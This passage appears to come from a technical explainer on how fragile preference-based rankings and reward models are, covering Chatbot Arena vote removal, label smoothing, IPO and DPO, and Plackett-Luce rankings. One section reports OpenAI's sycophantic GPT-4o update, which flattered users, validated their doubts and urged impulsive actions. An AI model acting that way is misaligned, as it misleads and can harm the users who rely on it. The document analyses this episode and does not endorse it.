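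The method finds the votes whose removal is estimated to narrow the gap between two models the most and adds up their estimated effects. It then removes those votes and fits the ranking model again. It starts with the closest pairs and stops when it finds a reversal. This takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Refitting confirms every reversal the method reports, so errors in the estimates can't produce false ones. The method can still miss reversals when several votes have a large effect together but none does alone.

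| Dataset | Judge | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
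| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were preview versions of GPT-4, and the paper is inconsistent about which ranked first. Removing two of the second-placed version's losses moved it into first place. Removing three comparisons was enough to change the top five, and removing one changed the top ten.

MT-bench was far more stable. It compares six models on 80 questions written to tell them apart, and expert annotators judge the answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions explain the difference. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also fairly stable with a language model as the judge. The closeness of the competitors clearly matters. Changing the leader took 38 votes after the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena match involving the second-placed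 model, and 63 after they removed the models in second to fifth place. The basketball results, which involve no judgements of taste, are about as fragile as the Chatbot Arena results judged by a language model.

### Why upsets count for so much

In both decisive votes, a GPT-4 model lost to a lower-ranked model, Vicuna-13b in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7b in the other. The main text ranks these opponents 43rd and 45th, although an appendix ranks Vicuna 22nd. One user had asked how to make an installable Python package, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. Vicuna's answer is cut off before the end. When shown the answers, GPT-5.1 predicted that a typical user would clearly prefer GPT-4's in both cases.

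Upsets have so much influence because the last factor in the formula, $y_n - \hat p_n$, is the difference between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 98% chance of beating a weak opponent, this factor is 0.02 for a win and −0.98 for a loss. Removing the loss therefore changes the model's score 49 times as much as removing a win against the same opponent.

Even so, the change is small. If a model has 1,000 matches for which $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ averages 0.2, and its opponents' scores are held fixed, removing one such loss raises its score by about $0.98/200$, or 0.005. Removing two raises its chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 50.2%, so two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are practically tied.

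On the leaderboard, the order changes while the probabilities hardly move, which is the reverse of what happened with Models A and B. Both cases involve dissenting votes on strong preferences, which on a leaderboard are upsets. In the earlier example, one or two such votes could transform the unseen preference between $i$ and $j$ because they were connected only through $k$. A few dissenting votes have far less effect on the scores of top chatbots, which play each other and dozens of other opponents.

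### Worst cases and ordinary noise

A result that depends on two particular votes may still hold when votes are removed at random. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes, 100 times for each dataset. Chatbot Arena's leader under human judges stayed the same in 77 trials, and in 97 when they removed only 0.1%. The leader never changed in the other eight datasets. A random 1% has only about a one in 10,000 chance of including both decisive votes, so most of the 23 changes on Chatbot Arena must have come from the combined effect of many other votes. This usually means that the lead is within sampling error.

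A lead can be statistically significant even if removing a few votes, chosen to hurt the leader most, would reverse it. Suppose one model beats another in 5,100 of 10,000 matches. Its lead of 200 is twice the standard error, which is conventionally enough to call it significant, but removing 201 of its wins, or about 2% of the data, puts it behind. With a million matches, a lead of two standard errors is 2,000 votes, and removing about 0.2% of the data can reverse it. For a lead of a given number of standard errors, the share of votes that must be removed to reverse it shrinks as the number of matches grows.

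LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, also publishes rankings in which one model ranks above another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. Under this method, changing the group of models in first place on Chatbot Arena took 29 votes instead of 2. Those 29 votes are still only 0.05% of the data, but the interval-based ranking shows readers the near-tie, which a single order does not.

Errors that all push in one direction are the greater practical concern. Someone who wanted to promote a model could target exactly the votes that matter. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred rigged votes, among 1.7 million, substantially changed the top of the Arena rankings. Enough careless voting can also do harm. Huang and colleagues also cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

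Huang and colleagues did not test reward models, and their results do not transfer directly because a reward model's scores depend on shared features. But the same kind of calculation could in principle find the training labels that most influence a reward model's prediction of a particular unseen preference. In the label-flipping experiments on HH-RLHF, errors in a consistent direction lowered average accuracy far more than scattered errors did, which matches the pattern seen with rigged votes.

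### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies seldom publish enough detail to show what a changed reward does in a deployed system. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, is an exception. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

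The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the reward signal from users' clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, and that the clicks had probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

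The episode resembles the problem studied here because a change to the mix of rewards had broad effects on behaviour that the standard measurements missed, but it is only suggestive. OpenAI did not say how much weight the new signal had, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change was small. Clicks also differ from comparisons between two responses, and the model may have learned from them exactly what users rewarded, with no instability involved. Nothing in the account connects the outcome to strong preferences. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn and with the new signal at several weights.

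## Softening strong preferences and collecting longer rankings

Ensembles average out some training error, and similarity weighting corrects a lopsided mix of comparisons, but both leave strong preferences in place. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest addressing these preferences directly, either by weakening them or by asking annotators to rank three or more responses at a time instead of two.

### Fidelity against stability

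According to Xu and Kankanhalli, a developer can either model strong preferences faithfully and accept fragile predictions about other pairs, or weaken those preferences and get steadier predictions. They suggest that the first option may be better for a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and the second for a general-purpose model, which has to handle many unseen preferences.

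Strong preferences make sense for a narrow safety filter, which needs a wide gap between dangerous and acceptable answers. Nobody uses the filter to choose between two acceptable answers, where its predictions are fragile. A general-purpose reward model makes such choices constantly, but it also has to stop the policy from answering dangerous requests, and weakening its strong preferences makes it less effective at that.

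Suppose annotators prefer refusing a dangerous request to complying with it 999 times in 1,000, but the developer records this preference as 0.9. The gap between the reward scores for refusing and complying falls from 6.9 to 2.2. If the starting policy complies with 10% of such requests and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 1, the best policy complies about 110 times per million requests under the 0.999 reward and about 12,000 times under the 0.9 reward. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.32 would restore the refusal rate from the 0.999 reward, but it would also magnify every other preference. A mild preference for a friendlier tone that doubled the odds of a friendly answer when $\beta$ was 1 would now multiply them by about nine.

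A softened penalty for danger can also be outweighed by several small advantages. Suppose detail and a friendly tone together add 2.5 points to a response's score. A dangerous answer with both will score well below a plain refusal if danger subtracts 6.9 points, but above it if danger subtracts only 2.2.

### How a cap changes an unseen prediction

One way to soften preferences is to penalise large scores, for example by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(r_c^2 + r_r^2)$ to the loss for each comparison, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. If the same response in a pair is always chosen, the gap $d = r_c - r_r$ stops growing when $\sigma(-d) = \lambda d/2$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the gap stops at 3.9, which gives a predicted probability of 0.98 that this response is chosen. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it stops at 2.1, and the probability is 0.89.

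Label smoothing instead treats every recorded choice as slightly uncertain. For a score gap of $d$ in favour of the chosen response, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

The smoothed loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 1-\varepsilon$, so the gap $d$ that minimizes it for a pair is never wider than $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. On average, smoothing changes a preference $p$ to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, just as randomly flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels does.

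The table shows the effect of smoothing on the example with options $i$, $j$ and $k$, where $k$ beats $j$ 2% of the time. Each of the last three columns starts from a different dataset, and the models fit the smoothed labels exactly.

| $\varepsilon$ | Widest gap | $p_{ij}$ if $i$ beats $k$ 99% of the time | If 99.99% | If 98.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.67 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
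| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the last two datasets give predictions 8 percentage points apart instead of 49. However, the prediction from the original data also falls from 0.67 to 0.54, so the model loses most of what the data implied about $i$ and $j$. With a hard cap of 3 on every gap, $i$ and $j$ would each lead $k$ by exactly 3 in all three datasets. The model would then predict 0.50 each time, which is stable only because the prediction no longer depends on the data.

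Smoothing also helps against training error. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target for $i$ over $k$ is 0.941. Model A's value of 0.9999 then adds 0.32 to the loss per comparison, up from 0.036 without smoothing, so training corrects it much more strongly.

A cap helps because it compresses wide gaps more than narrow ones. For the same reason, it hides the difference between two options that both win easily. Halving all the scores would not work, since Models A and B would still predict 0.93 and 0.50 for $i$ over $j$.

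### Preferences that always go one way

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that strong preferences can cancel the KL penalty. If one response always beats another, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite, and the best policy never produces the losing response, however large the penalty's weight $\beta$ is. The penalty restrains the policy less as preferences become more one-sided.

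A mild preference can also produce unanimous labels by chance. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a single annotator's label always looks unanimous. In such cases, softening may bring the recorded preference closer to the true one, which would remove the trade-off with fidelity.

Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem partly by accident. Developers regularise their reward models, which keeps the scores from reaching the extremes that would fit the labels best. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

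Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, while IPO maximises the average probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}{\pi(y_r)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

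The fraction is the factor by which training has changed the policy's odds of producing $y_c$ instead of $y_r$. DPO keeps pushing this factor up, but IPO has a fixed target. If there are only two responses and the starting policy produces them equally often, training with IPO leads the policy to produce the preferred one 62% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$. Training with DPO would lead it to produce that response 100% of the time in both cases. IPO's target for the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, as DPO defines them, is always 0.5, which is a very mild preference.

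Azar and colleagues tested both methods on toy problems. When the data compared each pair of three options once and all the comparisons fit a single ranking, DPO converged to always choosing the top option at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the starting policy when $\beta$ was large.

Another of their examples is less convincing. One of its four options beats each of the others 75% of the time, but they report that DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ favours a different option, which beats one rival 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. They attribute this to the 99% preference. But if every pair is equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by average win rate, which is 0.69 for the consistent winner and 0.50 for the option DPO reportedly favoured, counting each option as tied with itself. DPO at its optimum would therefore favour the consistent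 winner, so the reported result must depend on which comparisons they sampled or on how training went.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed target also has a drawback. IPO changes the starting model's odds by a set amount. The more strongly that model favors the worse answer, the more likely this change is to be too small to reverse the preference. Suppose the starting model produces a dangerous answer 1,000 times as often as a refusal. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is to multiply the odds of refusing by 148, which would still leave the dangerous answer about seven times as likely. Only a $\beta$ below 0.072 would make refusal the more likely response.

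Some researchers accept this drawback even in safety training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a method based on IPO and cites as one reason that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL penalty.

### Tests on reward models

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of restraining scores in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the sizes of a reward model's internal representations vary widely, and they blame this for errors on unfamiliar text. Their remedy penalises the square of the average score in each training batch. This doesn't directly limit the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the average unchanged. Any benefit must come indirectly, through the way the network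 computes its scores.

They used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth and measured how well new reward models reproduced its rankings. For one ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the rank correlation on new prompts was 0.705, but it fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from language models absent from the training data. The penalty on the batch average gave the best results in all four settings. A hard limit on the score gap, which is closer to what Xu and Kankanhalli propose, occasionally did better than ordinary training when the responses came from new language models. Normalising the scores did worse than ordinary training in every setting.

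Hong and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a high-quality public dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs differ only subtly.

| Penalty strength | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 95.9% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 95.1% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 95.4% | 70.2% |
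| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 96.0% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy by 7.9 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 6.5 on easy ones, so the overall score hardly changed. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy will perform, while accuracy on easy pairs predicts almost nothing. Accuracy on safety questions stayed about the same, but accuracy does not measure whether the gap between safe and unsafe answers narrowed.

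A small policy trained with the 0.001 model gave answers 39% shorter than those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its win rate, corrected for length, was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy. The abstract's "7% increase" is the relative size of this 0.6-percentage-point difference. These results support restraining scores to improve a reward model, but they don't show that two retrained models would agree more often on unseen pairs.

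Developers can also target one kind of instability without weakening strong preferences. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. This roughly halved the accuracy lost on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench when they transformed the inputs, and it also helped with transformations other than paraphrasing. When they used the model in alignment, the resulting outputs beat those obtained with a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

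*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a more radical change, replacing each response's single score with a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The probability that $A$ beats $B$ is the chance that a rating drawn for $A$ is higher than one drawn for $B$. Two good answers can both beat a bad one almost every time, while the prediction between them depends only on how their own rating distributions overlap. The theorem on strong preferences does not apply, because the prediction no longer comes from a single score difference. But training pushes winning responses towards the top rating, so two answers that nearly always win may both end up there, much as they would under a hard cap.

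A 32-billion-parameter model of this kind averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. The comparison is weak evidence about the bounded scale itself, because the models start from different language models and the Bradley-Terry model was more accurate on two of the four benchmarks.

### Whether longer rankings are more stable

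Xu and Kankanhalli's other remedy uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which an annotator picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For three options,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

They prove that for rankings of three or more options, the region where the probability changes more than $M$ times as fast as another has an area of

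$$\frac{b^2}{6aM^2}$$

where $a$ is greater than 1 and $b$ is between 0 and 1. Both depend on the odds between the other options. This area is always smaller than the one for pairs, which is close to $1/(3M^2)$ for large $M$. Adding options raises $a$ and lowers $b$, so the area shrinks further. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that longer rankings make preference models more robust, though they cost more to collect.

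The algebra is right, but the two areas measure different things. In the result for pairs, the model infers the preference between $i$ and $j$ through a third option. In the result for rankings, a ranking's probability depends on the direct odds for every pair in it. Xu and Kankanhalli vary one of these odds and hold the rest fixed.

A Plackett-Luce model cannot change the odds of $A$ over $B$ without also changing the odds of at least one of them against $C$, because all the odds come from the same scores.

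For a single pair, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the ranking calculation gives an area of $1/(6M^2)$, about half of what the other calculation gives for pairs. The same Bradley-Terry model would therefore look more robust simply because the method had changed.

A fair comparison would use the same unseen preference under Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce. The result would be the same for both, because the probability that $i$ ranks above $j$ is the same under both, regardless of what else is in the ranking. The probabilities of whole rankings are no more stable. In the running example, the probability of ranking $i$ first, $j$ second and $k$ last is 0.65 with the scores implied by the data, 0.98 with Model A's and 0.49 with Model B's. Models A and B differ by 49 percentage points, the same as for the probability that $i$ ranks above $j$.

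### What longer rankings can add

Rankings can still help by supplying more information. For example, ranking four responses covers six pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of using such data: fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings, and splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting them as if they were separate comparisons. It shows that fitting whole rankings is more efficient with large samples.

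For three equally good responses, splitting rankings into pairs increases the variance of an estimated score gap by only about 4%. But one ranking carries only as much information about the score gaps as 2.3 independent comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, so a developer who treats the pairs as independent will calculate standard errors that are 13% too small.

These gains also depend on annotators behaving as the Plackett-Luce model assumes. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that under this model, one ranking with several copies of two items would yield several independent comparisons of them. They doubt this would work with people, since the same person is unlikely to judge each pair of copies afresh. The same doubt applies to rankings of near-duplicate responses.

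Rankings can also reveal disagreement that does not show up in separate pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying distinct types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, rather than pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and the other half rank them $Z$, $Y$, $X$. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random, but the rankings show only two of the six possible orders. A reward model with a single score per response still could not represent this difference.

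For the unseen preference between $i$ and $j$, a ranking helps because annotators see both options together. Asking them to compare $i$ and $j$ directly would do the same with less work, since about 30 direct comparisons are as useful as the 2,000 indirect ones in the earlier example. A developer who knows which pair matters should therefore collect that comparison.

Usually, though, developers don't know in advance which pairs will matter. They can ask annotators to rank several responses drawn from the current policy, which gives direct comparisons between many responses of similar quality. The mix of responses also matters here, because ranking one good answer to the kettle question against three that recommend sandpaper covers six pairs but never compares two good answers.
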